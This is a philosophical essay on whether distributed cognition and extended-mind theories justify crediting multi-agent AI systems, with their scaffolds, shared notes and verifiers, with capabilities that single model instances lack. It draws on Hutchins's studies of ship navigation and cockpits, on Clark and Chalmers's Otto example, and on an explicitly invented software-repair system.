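# Distributed and extended cognition as grounds for ascribing capabilities to AI collectives

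## The question: what has the capability when many parts do the work?

Distributed cognition is the view that a group of people, together with their artifacts and procedures, can be a cognitive system. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins developed it largely by studying navigation teams on ships. The extended mind, proposed by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers in 1998, is the view that things outside an agent's body, such as a notebook, can be parts of that agent's mind. Both accounts began with people, but AI developers now build systems that could be described in the same ways. In these systems, many running copies of a language model use tools, shared notes and fixed procedures to finish jobs that no single copy finishes. The question is whether either account justifies saying that such a system has a capability its parts lack.

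This question matters in practice. Trott's *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"* uses arithmetic as an example. A language model connected to a calculator will probably get more sums right than the same sort of model without one, and anyone choosing software for a maths tutor needs to know which of the two produced the good scores. They can't tell from the claim that "language models can do arithmetic".

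### Models, instances and scaffolds

A model is a trained network, which engineers identify by its architecture (the layout of its computations) and its parameters (the numbers set by training). A language model takes in text and produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a language model on its own has no memory between calls and no loop, so it stops after answering one prompt. Its output can include a request to run a tool, but another program has to run the tool.

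An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context, the text it is working from. Two instances of the same model have identical parameters but may have nothing else in common. If one has read a file, the other has no access to the contents until a person or program puts them into its context.

The scaffold is the code, prompts, tools and memory around a model, though usage is inconsistent. Hugging Face separates the scaffolding (instructions, tool descriptions, what carries over from step to step) from the harness (the code that calls the model and decides when to stop), but acknowledges that well-known products call all of it a harness. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and defines an agentic language model as a model plus a harness. "Scaffold" can cover both. The simplest scaffold is a loop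 of code that calls the model, carries out any command in its output, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the output indicates that the job is finished.

In an orchestrated system, a scaffold divides work among several instances and tools and combines the results. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one such system step by step. A lead instance reads the user's query, drafts a plan and saves it to an external memory, because the scaffold cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (short chunks of text) and the plan could be lost. It then creates subagents, each an instance with its own context and a written task. The subagents search in parallel and send back condensed findings. The lead instance reads these and either requests more searches or passes everything to a final instance that adds the citations. The instances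 exchange information only as text, in prompts, returned results or stored files.

In a later engineering post, Anthropic described a system for building whole applications in which the agents communicate only through files. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification. A generator and an evaluator then agree on what a finished piece of work must do, the generator writes the code, and the evaluator clicks through the running program and reports faults. Given the same one-sentence request for a video-game maker, a single agent produced a program whose games did not respond to input, while the three-part system produced one whose games could be played, at more than twenty times the cost. This is one developer's comparison on one request, but results like it lead people to speak of a capability that the parts lack.

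How the work is organised matters, as well as the number of instances. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* reports on experiments at Cursor, which makes coding tools. The first design gave all agents equal status and had them claim tasks in a shared file. Twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three, and they avoided the hard tasks. The next design had planners to create tasks, workers to carry them out and a judge to decide after each cycle whether to continue. It ran for close to a week on building a web browser. Lin gives no success rate for either design, so the evidence is a builder's account rather than a measurement.

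### Having a capability and showing it

A capability is a disposition to succeed reliably at a kind of task when it is attempted in suitable conditions. Dispositions persist when nothing triggers them. A glass in a cupboard is fragile even if nobody has dropped it, and a system that can repair software keeps that capability while idle.

A single success or failure does not settle whether something has a capability. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* with Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he gets one vase right, he may have been lucky. If he gets one wrong in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability, because bad light affects his performance but not his competence. Kevin might also get every vase right because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels, in which case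 his perfect record is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. The same problem arises when a benchmark's answers appear in a language model's training data.

A test score is therefore evidence from which someone infers a capability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, write out the inference that most AI testing takes for granted, which comes from classical test theory:

φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε random error, which averages out over repeated tests. They argue that for AI systems this is too simple, and that a more realistic version is

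φ = θ + s(x) + r(h) + g(c) + … + ε

where s(x) is the shift due to the phrasing of the question, r(h) the shift due to settings such as how randomly the model's output is sampled, and g(c) the shift due to context, such as the standing instructions in the prompt. These shifts are systematic. Running the same test a hundred times under the same instructions does not remove them.

In this equation, a scaffold goes into g(c), along with the lighting in Kevin's room, if it is one of the background conditions (whatever an evaluator varies around the thing tested without counting it as part of that thing). If it is part of the thing tested, it goes into θ. An evaluator cannot tell which is right from the scores alone. Harding and Sharadin put scaffolding among the background conditions and call the choice largely conventional, but they allow that when a scaffold chains model calls together in complex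 ways, it seems right to count the result as a new model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* instead says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model working together.

The choice would matter little if scaffolds barely changed the scores. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models with four scaffolds, using 15 simulated retail-service tasks for each combination. One model's score fell by 0.267, or four tasks, between its best scaffold and its worst. The samples are tiny, though, and rerunning one combination with nothing changed moved its score from 0.733 to 0.867, a difference of two tasks. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), by contrast, found that across many benchmarks the effects of model choice spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the effects of scaffold choice. But its scaffolds include finished products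 such as Claude Code and Codex, and a small difference between two good scaffolds is weak evidence of how much a model loses when it has almost no scaffold.

### An invented repair system

The following system and all its figures are invented. It repairs faults in software. A planner reads the fault report, splits the problem into tasks and writes them in a shared notes file. Three workers, running the same model as the planner, take the tasks, look up documentation with a search tool, edit the code and record what they found in the notes file. A verifier runs the program's tests on each proposed repair and reports which fail. The planner reads the notes and either accepts a repair or sets new tasks.

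| Configuration | Faults repaired |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72% |
| Full system without the search tool | 70% |
| Full system without the verifier | 51% |
| Full system without the notes file | 40% |
| One instance in a bare loop | 18% |
| Full scaffold with a weaker model | 6% |
| Weaker model in a bare loop | 2% |

### What "no component has it alone" requires

An instance is only one part of the system, so the gap between its 18% repair rate and the full system's 72% does not show that the capability belongs to the whole. Suppose the scaffold contained a library of ready-made patches that fixed 70% of faults by look-up. The full system would still score far above the single instance, but the capability would belong almost entirely to the library.

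So each part needs its own test. Some of these tests are quick, since a notes file, a search tool, or a verifier that runs tests but writes no code can't repair anything by itself. The scaffold as a whole is harder to test because it does nothing without a model. The closest alternative is to substitute a weaker model and measure how often the system still succeeds. Here the weaker model succeeds 6% of the time in the scaffold and 2% in a bare loop, so the scaffold adds four points and is not supplying fixes from a hidden patch library. The same scaffold adds 54 points to the stronger model.

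*MedicalHarness* (2026), a study of language models on medical tasks, has a formula for this. It treats the score of model *m* in harness *h* as

score = μ + α(*m*) + β(*h*) + γ(*m*, *h*) + ε

with μ the overall average, α what the model contributes on average across harnesses, β what the harness contributes on average across models, γ their interaction, and ε the variation between repeated runs. In the repair system, the gap between 54 points and four shows up in γ. A single weaker model leaves one thing unsettled, however. The scaffold may need a strong model, or it may have been written around the habits of this particular one. That happens. Anthropic built one scaffold around clearing the context and starting afresh, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the context filled. Claude Opus 4.5 largely lacked the habit, and the resets came out. To tell the two explanations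 apart, one would run the repair scaffold with another model as strong as the original.

The single instance also needs a fair test, because several instances process far more text than one does, and that alone may help. Anthropic reports that its research system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test, but also that token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Suppose the lone instance in the invented example had an independent 18% chance of repairing any fault at each attempt. Four attempts would produce at least one good repair 55% of the time, and seven attempts 75%, which is more than the full system manages. Something would still have to pick out the good repair. Real attempts are also less useful than this, because success rates differ from task to task. If the instance always repairs the same easy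 18% of faults, a hundred attempts gain nothing. The invented figures don't include a budget, but a real claim that no component has the capability alone would have to state one.

The rows with one piece missing show what the full system depends on. Removing the notes file lowers the score by 32 points, but that doesn't mean a text file has 32 points' worth of skill at repairing software. Such results also don't last as models change. When Anthropic moved its application builder from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the evaluator became an unnecessary expense on tasks the newer model handled well, and kept helping only on tasks near the limit of that model's abilities.

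Even if the single instance had a fair budget and still scored 18%, it would be able to repair some software. No component alone would have the capability to repair most faults, so a claim about what the parts lack should specify the level of capability.

### Four answers

There are four views of what has the capability.

- Distributed cognition: the team has it, that is, the instances with their tools, notes and procedures, as a navigation team with its charts can fix a ship's position.
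- Extended mind: a model has it, once the model is enlarged by the tools and notes it relies on.
- Individualism: the parts have whatever capabilities there are, and the rest is equipment.
- Ability without cognition: the system has it, whether or not the system thinks.

Someone who holds any of these four views can accept every row of the table. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that a system made up of a language model and a harness may have a capacity that the bare model lacks, and they mention the extended mind as one way to think about this. They also report that nearly all the evidence on models working inside harnesses is behavioural, with hardly any on what goes on inside. Success rates are behavioural evidence too. The four views differ on how to read the sentence "this system can repair software".

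On the distributed view, the sentence is literally true, its subject is the team, and it is a claim about cognition. Locating a fault, working out a patch and rejecting bad patches are stages of one problem-solving process that runs across the planner, workers, notes and tests, and no one instance needs to contain all of it. The 40% score then belongs to a different and worse problem-solver, one without a notes file.

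On the extended-mind view, the sentence loosely describes one agent that keeps part of its memory in a file. This is easy to picture when one instance has its own file. In the repair system, four instances write to the same file, so anyone who holds this view needs to explain whose memory it is.

An individualist will treat the sentence as shorthand. On one reading, it means that the model can repair software when given notes, tests and sensibly divided tasks, just as a surveyor can measure a field when given a theodolite. The 18% and 72% figures then describe the same model in poor and good working conditions. Alternatively, the individualist may ascribe planning to the planner, patching to the workers and checking to the verifier, and deny that there is any further ability to repair software.

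If ability does not require cognition, the claim that the system can do the job is true as long as the system would reliably succeed when the job is attempted. This is close to the conditional analysis that Harding and Sharadin offer for single models. The claim does not imply that the system has beliefs, understanding or a mind. People already speak this way when they say that a dishwasher can clean glasses.

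## Distributed cognition: the capability belongs to the team and its tools

When a naval ship enters harbour, a team of sailors marks its position on a chart every few minutes. Hutchins (1995) watched and recorded such teams on the bridges of US Navy ships, and argued in *Cognition in the Wild* that the team and its tools together form a cognitive system. He concluded that groups have cognitive properties that nobody could predict from knowing the members alone, because those properties depend on how the group is organised. If he is right, the same reasoning may apply to a group of AI agents, such as a planner, three workers and a verifier that share a notes file.

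### One position fix

A bearing is the direction of a landmark from the ship, in degrees clockwise from north. If a lighthouse bears 090, it is due east of the ship, so the ship is somewhere on a line running due west from the lighthouse. A second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross.

Suppose that a ship is three miles west of a lighthouse and four miles south of a water tower, and that a church stands two miles east and two miles north of the ship. The three bearings are 090, 000 and 045. The philosopher Blomberg, in *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, summarises the cycle of work that Hutchins observed. The church's bearing would go through it like this:

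1. **Sighting.** A bearing taker points an alidade, a telescopic sight with a compass scale, at the church. The church's direction is now a mark on a scale, which the bearing taker reads as 045.
2. **Telephone report.** The bearing taker speaks the three digits into a telephone circuit. The bearing is now a sound, which is lost if nobody catches it.
3. **Bearing log.** A recorder on the bridge writes the digits in a log. They will now last, and anyone standing nearby can read them.
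4. **Plotted lines.** The plotter sets a protractor to 45 degrees, places its arm across the church's symbol on the chart and draws a line. The digits have become a line through every place from which the church would bear 045.
5. **Fix.** The plotter does the same for the lighthouse and the water tower, and marks the point where the lines cross.

In coordinates, with *x* miles east and *y* miles north, a landmark at (*a*, *b*) with bearing θ puts the ship on the line

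(*a* − *x*) cos θ = (*b* − *y*) sin θ

Two landmarks give two equations, which determine the two unknowns *x* and *y*. Nobody on the bridge writes down or solves these equations. One sailor lines up a sight and reads a scale, another writes down digits, and a third draws lines with a protractor. In a passage that Blomberg quotes, Hutchins says "each transformation is a trivial task for the person who performs it". Done in the right order, these tasks compute the ship's position.

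Hutchins uses "computation" to mean the creation, transformation and movement of representations, whether in a head or on paper. He borrows three levels of description from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Hutchins argues that a single description of what is computed fits both Western and traditional Micronesian navigation, although their methods and equipment are very different. So an observer can say what a navigation team computes without first determining how much of the work happens in anyone's head.

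### Errors that the team catches

Suppose the bearing taker misreads 045 as 054. Neither number looks wrong to someone reading digits off a scale, and Seifert and Hutchins observed in *Learning from Error* that bearing takers often work this way, as if reading a meter, although they know what the numbers are for. The plotter has to turn the digits back into a direction. A line drawn at 54 degrees misses the point where the other two lines cross, and the three lines form a triangle whose longest side is almost a mile. Three good bearings also form a triangle, but a small one, so a large one indicates an error. This is why the procedure calls for three bearings, although two would be enough to locate the ship.

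Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error in the teams they watched, but the teams caught and corrected virtually all of the errors, so the finished positions gave little sign of how many there had been. This is good evidence for a property of the team as a whole, since its results were much more reliable than its members' individual work.

Part of the team may be able to do the job alone. Seifert and Hutchins explain that one sailor navigates alone for most of a voyage. The team takes over in restricted waters, where the computation may be more than any individual can manage. A single navigator therefore has the capability to fix a ship's position, but only the team can do it as often as a ship near land requires. The claim about the invented repair system needed the same qualification.

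### The gyrocompass fails

An alidade can show true bearings because its scale takes north from the ship's gyrocompass. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, studied what one team did when an engineering breakdown on the way into a harbour disabled a vital instrument, the gyrocompass. Without it, an alidade shows only the angle between the landmark and the ship's bow, and someone has to calculate the rest:

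true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The compass heading comes from a magnetic compass. Deviation corrects for the ship's own magnetism, and variation corrects for the difference between magnetic and true north at that location. If the church were at 310 degrees from the bow, with a heading of 080, a deviation of 2 and a variation of 13, the sum would be 405. Subtracting a full circle of 360 gives 045 again.

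A crew can divide this sum in several ways. Working through all four terms for each of three landmarks takes nine additions. But the last three terms are the same for every landmark as long as the ship holds its course, so a crew that adds those first needs only five additions and can give the common part to one person.

Hutchins reports that the team tried different ways of doing the computation and dividing it among themselves, rather chaotically, before settling into a stable arrangement. The result was the kind of solution one would hope to get from a designer. The sailors worked out some of it consciously, but the division of cognitive labour came about as each person adjusted to what his own job seemed to require. Hutchins concludes that the organisation discovered the solution before any of the participants did.

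If nobody on the bridge had worked out the new division of labour, no individual's reasoning explains it. That alone does not show that the organisation literally discovered it. People who cut across a lawn can wear a path close to the shortest route without anyone planning it, and few would say that the walkers had a collective mind. The incident is better evidence that a team can adapt as a whole than that it can think.

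### A cockpit that remembers

Hutchins makes a more direct claim about cognition in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*. An airliner's wings are shaped for fast flight, so before landing the crew extends slats and flaps, which change the wings' shape so they can hold the aircraft up at lower speeds. The minimum safe speed depends on the slat and flap setting and on the aircraft's weight, so the crew needs a new set of speeds for every landing.

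About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the crew of a McDonnell Douglas MD-80 prepares the speeds for each slat and flap setting. The pilot who is not flying reads the weight from an instrument, say 121,600 pounds, and opens a booklet at the card for 122,000 pounds. The card gives 227 knots as the minimum with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128. The same pilot puts the card where both pilots can see it and reads out the speeds. Each pilot then slides small pointers called speed bugs to those speeds on the edge of an airspeed dial. Later, as the needle falls towards the first bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the slats and the other pilot moves the lever.

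The speeds exist in several media that last for different lengths of time. The printed booklet stays valid for the life of the aircraft, and nothing the crew does in flight changes it. The spoken numbers vanish at once, although the second pilot reads them back as a check. The bugs stay in position for this one approach, no matter how often other work interrupts the pilots.

Hutchins argues that a speed bug does not improve the pilot's memory, though most people would call it a memory aid. The pilot no longer needs the number 227 and only has to see whether the needle is near the bug. Another bug, which marks the target speed for the final approach, has a base about ten knots wide, so a pilot can tell whether the aircraft is within five knots of the target by checking whether the needle points to any part of the bug, with no subtraction. The engineers hadn't planned this use. Hutchins infers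 that the cockpit remembers the speeds, where remembering means that a system creates a representation inside itself, keeps it and uses it to organise what happens later.

The claim that the cockpit remembers its speeds depends heavily on that definition, which would also credit a cook and a kitchen timer with a joint memory. Hutchins accepts that in some sense the crew remembers the speeds too, and the pilots still have to remember which wing setting goes with which speed bug. But the cockpit example shows why it would be a mistake to judge the whole system by the pilots' recall. Pilots who would fail a quiz on the speeds ten minutes after setting them can still extend the slats at the right moment, because the speeds are marked on the dial.

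### Networks that agree too quickly

Hutchins could not repeatedly rearrange a ship's crew to see what changed, so he used computer simulations. He modelled each person in the group as a small neural network that settled on an interpretation of the evidence it received. Such networks show confirmation bias, meaning that once a network leans towards an interpretation, contrary evidence has little effect on it.

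Hutchins, in *The Commonsense Architecture of Group Intelligence* (2020), an online selection of passages from the 1995 book, describes what happened when he restarted the same community of networks repeatedly and made its members more persuasive each time. The networks rushed in groups to the available interpretations and then barely responded to further evidence. With less communication, the members were more likely to reach different interpretations, provided that they differed in at least one of three respects:

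- their underlying constraints, meaning which ideas fit together and which conflict
- the evidence available to them
- the state they started in

Hutchins concludes that a group whose members communicate very richly could have a worse confirmation bias than any of its members.

This case isolates the effect of organisation more cleanly than any of his others, because the individual networks stayed the same while the strength of their influence on one another changed. It also clarifies the claim that nobody can predict a group's properties from its members, since someone who knew both the members and how they communicated could predict the result by running the simulation.

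The evidence about real people is weaker. Hutchins says only that communication in a human community could "perhaps" be rich enough to cause this. He cites a 1982 study by Buckhout, in which groups of witnesses to a crime produced joint descriptions of the suspect. These were more complete than individual reports but also contained more errors.

### Four claims in one theory

Someone could accept all of these observations and still deny that the team is a cognitive system. Blomberg makes it easier to see where the disagreement would lie by dividing Hutchins's theory into four claims:

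- **Ethnography:** cognitive science has an inadequate picture of what minds do, and careful observation of people at work can supply a better one.
- **Computation:** a group of people with their tools is a computational system, and cognitive science should study it as a unit.
- **Extension:** a person's cognitive processes can include things outside the skin and skull.
- **Agency:** the group with its tools can itself have a form of agency, and can perceive, remember and reason.

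The extension claim resembles the thesis of Clark and Chalmers, which philosophers often cite Hutchins to support. Blomberg argues that the extension claim does not show that the team is a cognitive system. If the chart is part of the plotter's cognition and the alidade is part of the bearing taker's, the result is several people with extended minds. Treating them all as parts of one cognitive system requires a further reason.

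Hutchins argues that a system ends where interaction drops off sharply, but Blomberg replies that interaction is already thin inside the team, where only a few digits at a time pass along the telephone line. Clark's test is instead whether a person's brain has adapted through practice to rely on an outside resource, as it does when a tool becomes so familiar that its user stops noticing it. Blomberg allows that a whole team might interlock in a similar way, but he doubts that this would matter much, since there is no person besides the individual sailors to whom the tools could become familiar.

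Another, indirect argument is that each enlarged individual may depend so heavily on the others that cognitive science has to study the whole team. Blomberg answers that if heavy dependence means dense interaction, then everything an individual depends heavily on is already inside the enlarged individual, and nothing is left to justify a larger unit. He allows that some other measure of dependence might do better. Even then, dependence would only be a reason to study the team, and supporters of embedded cognition, who place all thinking inside people, can accept that reason too.

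Blomberg therefore thinks that the theory relies on the agency claim. If the team is an agent, the computations inside it are plausibly its thinking. He admits that this argues backwards, because the agency claim needs defending as much as the conclusion does, and he does not say whether the claim is true. He suggests that it might be supported by representations that play a part in the team's computation but that no member uses as representations of their own. If a system contained such representations, an explanation in terms of its members alone would probably be inadequate.

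The position fix is not a good example of this. The digits may mean little to the bearing taker, but the plotter understands them as a direction. Blomberg mentions the philosopher Ronald Giere, who is willing to call the team a cognitive system but says the knowledge of the ship's position is in the plotter's head.

Software could easily meet Blomberg's condition. Suppose the repair system's scaffold counts how often each task fails its tests and drops a task after the third failure, but never puts the count into an instance's context. The count affects what the system does, although no instance reads it. But a counter is poor evidence that the system is an agent. A condition this easy to meet may help explain what a claim of agency would mean, but meeting it can't show that the claim is true.

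### Starting from the task

Davies and Michaelian identify a cognitive system by its task, which lets them avoid the question of agency. They start with a piece of information processing and ask which parts carry it out, rather than starting with an agent and asking how far its mind extends. They apply this method to the human visual system, which is smaller than a person, and to a biomedical engineering laboratory, which is larger. In both cases the task is to turn one representation into another. They do not claim that a laboratory has beliefs or is conscious.

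The approach is meant to prevent what philosophers call cognitive bloat, where a theory that counts one outside object as part of a cognitive system has no principled way of excluding others. Researchers can find out what a part does by removing it and seeing what changes. Davies and Michaelian note that AI researchers do this to their programs in ablation experiments, much as biologists study the effects of damage to an animal's brain.

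The rows in the repair system's results with one piece missing are ablations of this kind. For repairing software, the notes file matters a good deal and the search tool hardly matters. For finding the right page of documentation, the search tool might matter most and the verifier might not matter at all. The same equipment would then contain different cognitive systems for different tasks, just as a hospital has one team for surgery and another for payroll.

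Ablation alone can't settle which components belong to the system, since cutting off the electricity would reduce the success rate to zero and nobody counts the power station as a component. The approach excludes the power station because the station processes none of the information in the task. But this criterion doesn't determine which information-processing tasks are cognitive. Payroll, for example, is an information-processing task, but someone who doubts that ship navigation teams think will probably also doubt that payroll departments do.

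Blomberg raises a related objection at the end of his paper. Social scientists already have ways to study organisations and their roles, records and routines, so calling an organisation cognitive might be arbitrary and add nothing.

Hutchins's studies contain a partial answer. A description of the pilots' roles would say that one flies and the other reads out speeds. It could easily leave out the marker on the airspeed dial, called a bug, which lets the pilots check their speed by looking instead of subtracting. That detail explains why the crew can do the job while busy, and Hutchins found it by following each representation from one medium to the next. But this supports the computation claim, and his explanation would work without the word "cognitive". The capability doesn't depend on that word either, since a ship's navigation team could fix its position every few minutes even if Giere,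 Blomberg and Hutchins never agreed on whether the team was thinking.

### The repair system as a crew

The account fits the repair system quite closely. Each part turns one representation into another: a fault report becomes a list of tasks, then edited code, then test results. Anyone who can read the system's files can watch the representations change, just as an observer on the bridge can watch the log and the chart. Like the third bearing, the verifier's tests show that something went wrong, but not at which step.

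In *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things*, Hutchins recalls accusing cognitive science of a "fundamental category error" because it treated what a person does in interaction with the surroundings as a property of the person alone. It is easy to make the same mistake with AI systems, for example by reporting 72% as the model's own success rate and leaving out the notes, tests and division of work.

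The fit is worse in one respect, because writing a patch is harder than the bearing taker's trivial job. Navigation teams give their simplest jobs to novices, but when a weaker model fills every role in the repair system, the success rate drops to 6%. So the organisation explains less of the repair system's success than of the ship's, but it still explains a good deal, since the success rate drops from 72% to 40% without the notes file.

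There are three further differences between sailors and instances that might undermine the comparison.

**Sailors retain what they learn.** They start with the simplest jobs and move up, and Seifert and Hutchins noticed that this progression follows the path of the data, from gathering bearings to processing them. A plotter who sees a bad bearing has therefore usually taken bearings and can guess what went wrong. Sailors also learn by overhearing others being corrected. An instance in the repair system learns nothing from earlier runs unless information from them is added to its context.

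This matters less than it may appear to, because a capability is a standing disposition, and a team can have one without having learned it on the job. If a navy replaced a whole crew each morning with strangers who had the same training, the new crew could still fix the ship's position that day, but they would be worse at recovering from surprises. The gyrocompass team changed its own division of labour during an incident. By contrast, Lin described how Cursor's coding agents slowed one another down by sharing a single task file, and there the developers came up with the next design. A scaffold that let the planner reassign roles might allow a recovery similar to the ship's. To find out, an engineer could disable the notes file halfway through a run and see whether the instances found another way to share what they knew. We can't tell from the 40% figure, because it comes from runs that had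 no notes file from the start.

**Copies of one model have the same knowledge.** The planner and the workers have identical parameters, while sailors' knowledge only partly overlaps. According to Seifert and Hutchins, catching someone else's error takes access to it, knowledge of the process, attention, and often a different perspective. A copy has all the knowledge that went into the mistake, which should help it catch the mistake. But it may also be prone to the same mistake, and then its agreement is weak evidence that the work is right.

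Hutchins's simulated networks kept their interpretations diverse through differences in their underlying constraints, the evidence they received and their starting state. Copies of one model have the same underlying constraints, but they can still differ in evidence and in starting state, which for an instance would include the prompt. A scaffold that puts every worker's conclusions into every other worker's context removes much of the difference in evidence as well. This suggests that workers should sometimes finish their own diagnosis before they read the notes. However, Hutchins's networks were far simpler than language models, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

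Instances with the same parameters can still be separate parts, though. The plotter catches a bad bearing partly because drawing a line requires thinking about the number differently than reading it off a scale does. Instances with different tasks and contexts can differ in the same way. The verifier is even safer from shared errors, because whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what the workers believed when they wrote it.

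The instances also have fewer ways to resolve a misunderstanding. UCSD's *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 5*, a course guide to Hutchins's chapter on communication, explains that the sailors not only encode and decode messages but also negotiate their meaning, using whatever is around them. A worker that finds an ambiguous line in the notes file has only text to go on, and it has to guess unless the scaffold lets it ask the planner.

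If we denied the repair system the capability on the grounds that engineers did the real problem-solving when they designed the scaffold, we would have to deny it to the navigation team as well. Outsiders also determined most of what happens on a bridge or in a cockpit. Hutchins says that federal regulations or airline policy require virtually all of the cockpit practices he describes, and the pilots did not work out the speeds printed on the cards. On the ship, surveyors had measured the positions of the landmarks long before the plotter drew a line through them.

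A supporter of distributed cognition could respond by adding the designers to the system. Hutchins (2013) makes roughly this move in *The cultural ecosystem of human cognition*, where he proposes that researchers turn from local examples of extended mind to the whole cultural surroundings in which people think. Adding the designers may be a good way to explain where a capability came from, but it doesn't help determine what the capability belongs to now. If the engineers who wrote the repair scaffold all resigned, the system would still repair 72% of the faults.

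## Extended mind: the capability belongs to a model enlarged by its tools

Hutchins started from a team at work, while Clark and Chalmers (1998) started from one person. In *The Extended Mind*, they argued that a person's mind can extend beyond the body. If their argument also applies to AI, the invented repair system's 72% success rate may belong to one of its instances, enlarged by the tools and notes it uses.

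The philosopher Gertler divides their argument into two parts, one about processes such as calculating and another, which she considers more contentious, about beliefs.

### Rotating a shape in Tetris

In the computer game Tetris, shapes fall down the screen and the player has to fit them into the gaps below. Clark and Chalmers compare three ways of working out whether a shape will fit:

- The player imagines the shape turned round.
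- The player presses a button that turns the shape on the screen.
- The player, in some future year, uses a brain implant that turns the shape as fast as the computer does.

Imagining the shape is clearly cognition, and Clark and Chalmers think using the implant is too. The button does the same computation as the implant, but outside the player's head. They argue that nobody can reject the button as part of cognition just because of where it is, since whether the skull makes a difference is the point in dispute.

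Real Tetris players use the button this way. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, whose study Clark and Chalmers cite, calculated that turning a shape by 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the imagination takes about 1,000. As well as turning shapes to move them into position, players often turn them to find out whether they fit. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make thinking easier.

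Clark and Chalmers generalise from such cases to what philosophers now call the parity principle. If something outside the head plays a part in a task, and we would readily call it part of the cognitive process if it happened inside the head, then it is part of the cognitive process. The principle rules out location as a test of whether a process is cognitive, but it doesn't provide another test. Someone who is certain that pressing a button isn't thinking could use the same reasoning to conclude that using the implant isn't thinking either.

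The player and the button form a coupled system, in which each affects the other and both govern what happens next. Clark and Chalmers point out that removing the external part makes performance worse, just as removing part of the brain would. They argue that a resource only has to be there reliably when the person needs it. This answers the objection that a person's real mind is whatever they can take anywhere, and that buttons and calculators are too easy to lose. Brains are not perfectly reliable either, since people sleep and get drunk.

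### Inga, Otto and the notebook

Clark and Chalmers argue that some of a person's beliefs, and not only some of their thinking, can be outside the head. Their example is two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he always carries a notebook and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the museum in the notebook, reads that it is on 53rd Street and walks there too.

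Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook, because the entry does the same job for him that her memory does for her. They consider it pointlessly complicated to say that Otto only believed the address was in his notebook, since every explanation of what he does would then need an extra step about the notebook. They also imagine a twin whose brain is exactly like Otto's but whose notebook has the museum on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, so the two men have different beliefs although their brains are the same.

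Otto's notebook has four features that make this plausible:

1. **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it might be relevant.
2. **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
3. **Automatic trust:** he accepts what he reads as soon as he reads it.
4. **Earlier acceptance:** the entry is there because he consciously accepted the information in the past.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure about the fourth condition, since people may acquire beliefs without consciously accepting them. They also allow that conscious experience may depend only on what is inside the head. But they conclude that Otto extends beyond his body, because his beliefs are part of who he is and some of them are in the notebook.

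An extended mind differs from Hutchins's navigation team mainly in that its outside parts must belong to a particular agent. If a plotter leaves the team, another sailor can take over and the team continues. But if Otto dies, his notebook is no longer part of anyone's mind, even if a stranger picks it up and reads it.

### Tools unlike anything in the brain

A notebook works very differently from human memory, and critics have used this against the parity principle. Richard Menary and John Sutton developed a later version of the thesis that accepts the difference. Osler (2025) explains in *Hallucinating with AI* that this version allows an outside part to complement the brain instead of doing what the brain could do. The combined process must arise from the interaction between the two and would be different without the tool. Evelyn Tribble's work on the Globe Theatre describes an example.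 Actors there had to remember an enormous number of parts, and props, plot diagrams and positions on the stage helped them. None of these aids works like memory in the brain, so they could help where the brain would have struggled.

This version suits AI systems better. A language model can predict whether a program will pass its tests, but the repair system's verifier checks by running the program. It is unclear whether the verifier qualifies under the parity principle, because it is hard to say whether running a program in one's head would count as thinking. The complementary version can easily include the verifier. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of memory and tools for AI agents, similarly argues that outside aids often change the task. With good notes, for instance, a model only has to recognise the relevant fact rather than recall it.

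Under the parity principle, Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind because it does the job of a memory. Supporters of the complementary version give up that reason, so they need another. Showing that a tool is useful, or even indispensable, isn't enough, because supporters of embedded cognition, such as the philosopher Robert Rupert, already accept that.

Osler answers that being part of someone's thinking is a matter of degree. She uses a list of criteria by Richard Heersmink that includes how much information flows between person and tool, how long the person keeps using the tool, how far they trust it and how much it changes their thinking. Otto's notebook scores highly, while a metro map that a tourist uses for a few days scores much lower.

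### A model with a notebook

Van Duijn and colleagues directly compare AI agents to Otto. A language model's context is like working memory, and its parameters hold long-term knowledge that only more training can change. The files in a harness are like Otto's notebook. The researchers describe adding such equipment as "moving cognition" from the model to the system. A system can track the state of the world in an external map, check its own work in separate verification steps and let several agents share a memory. People can inspect the map and the memory much more easily than a model's parameters. But "the system" could mean either an enlarged model or a team.

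Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, tested the comparison with Otto on a chatbot called Digital Andy, which answers questions as if it were Clark. They divided 58 of his publications, nearly 980,000 words, into passages and stored them in a database. When a user asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and puts them into the prompt of a GPT-3.5 model along with the question. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

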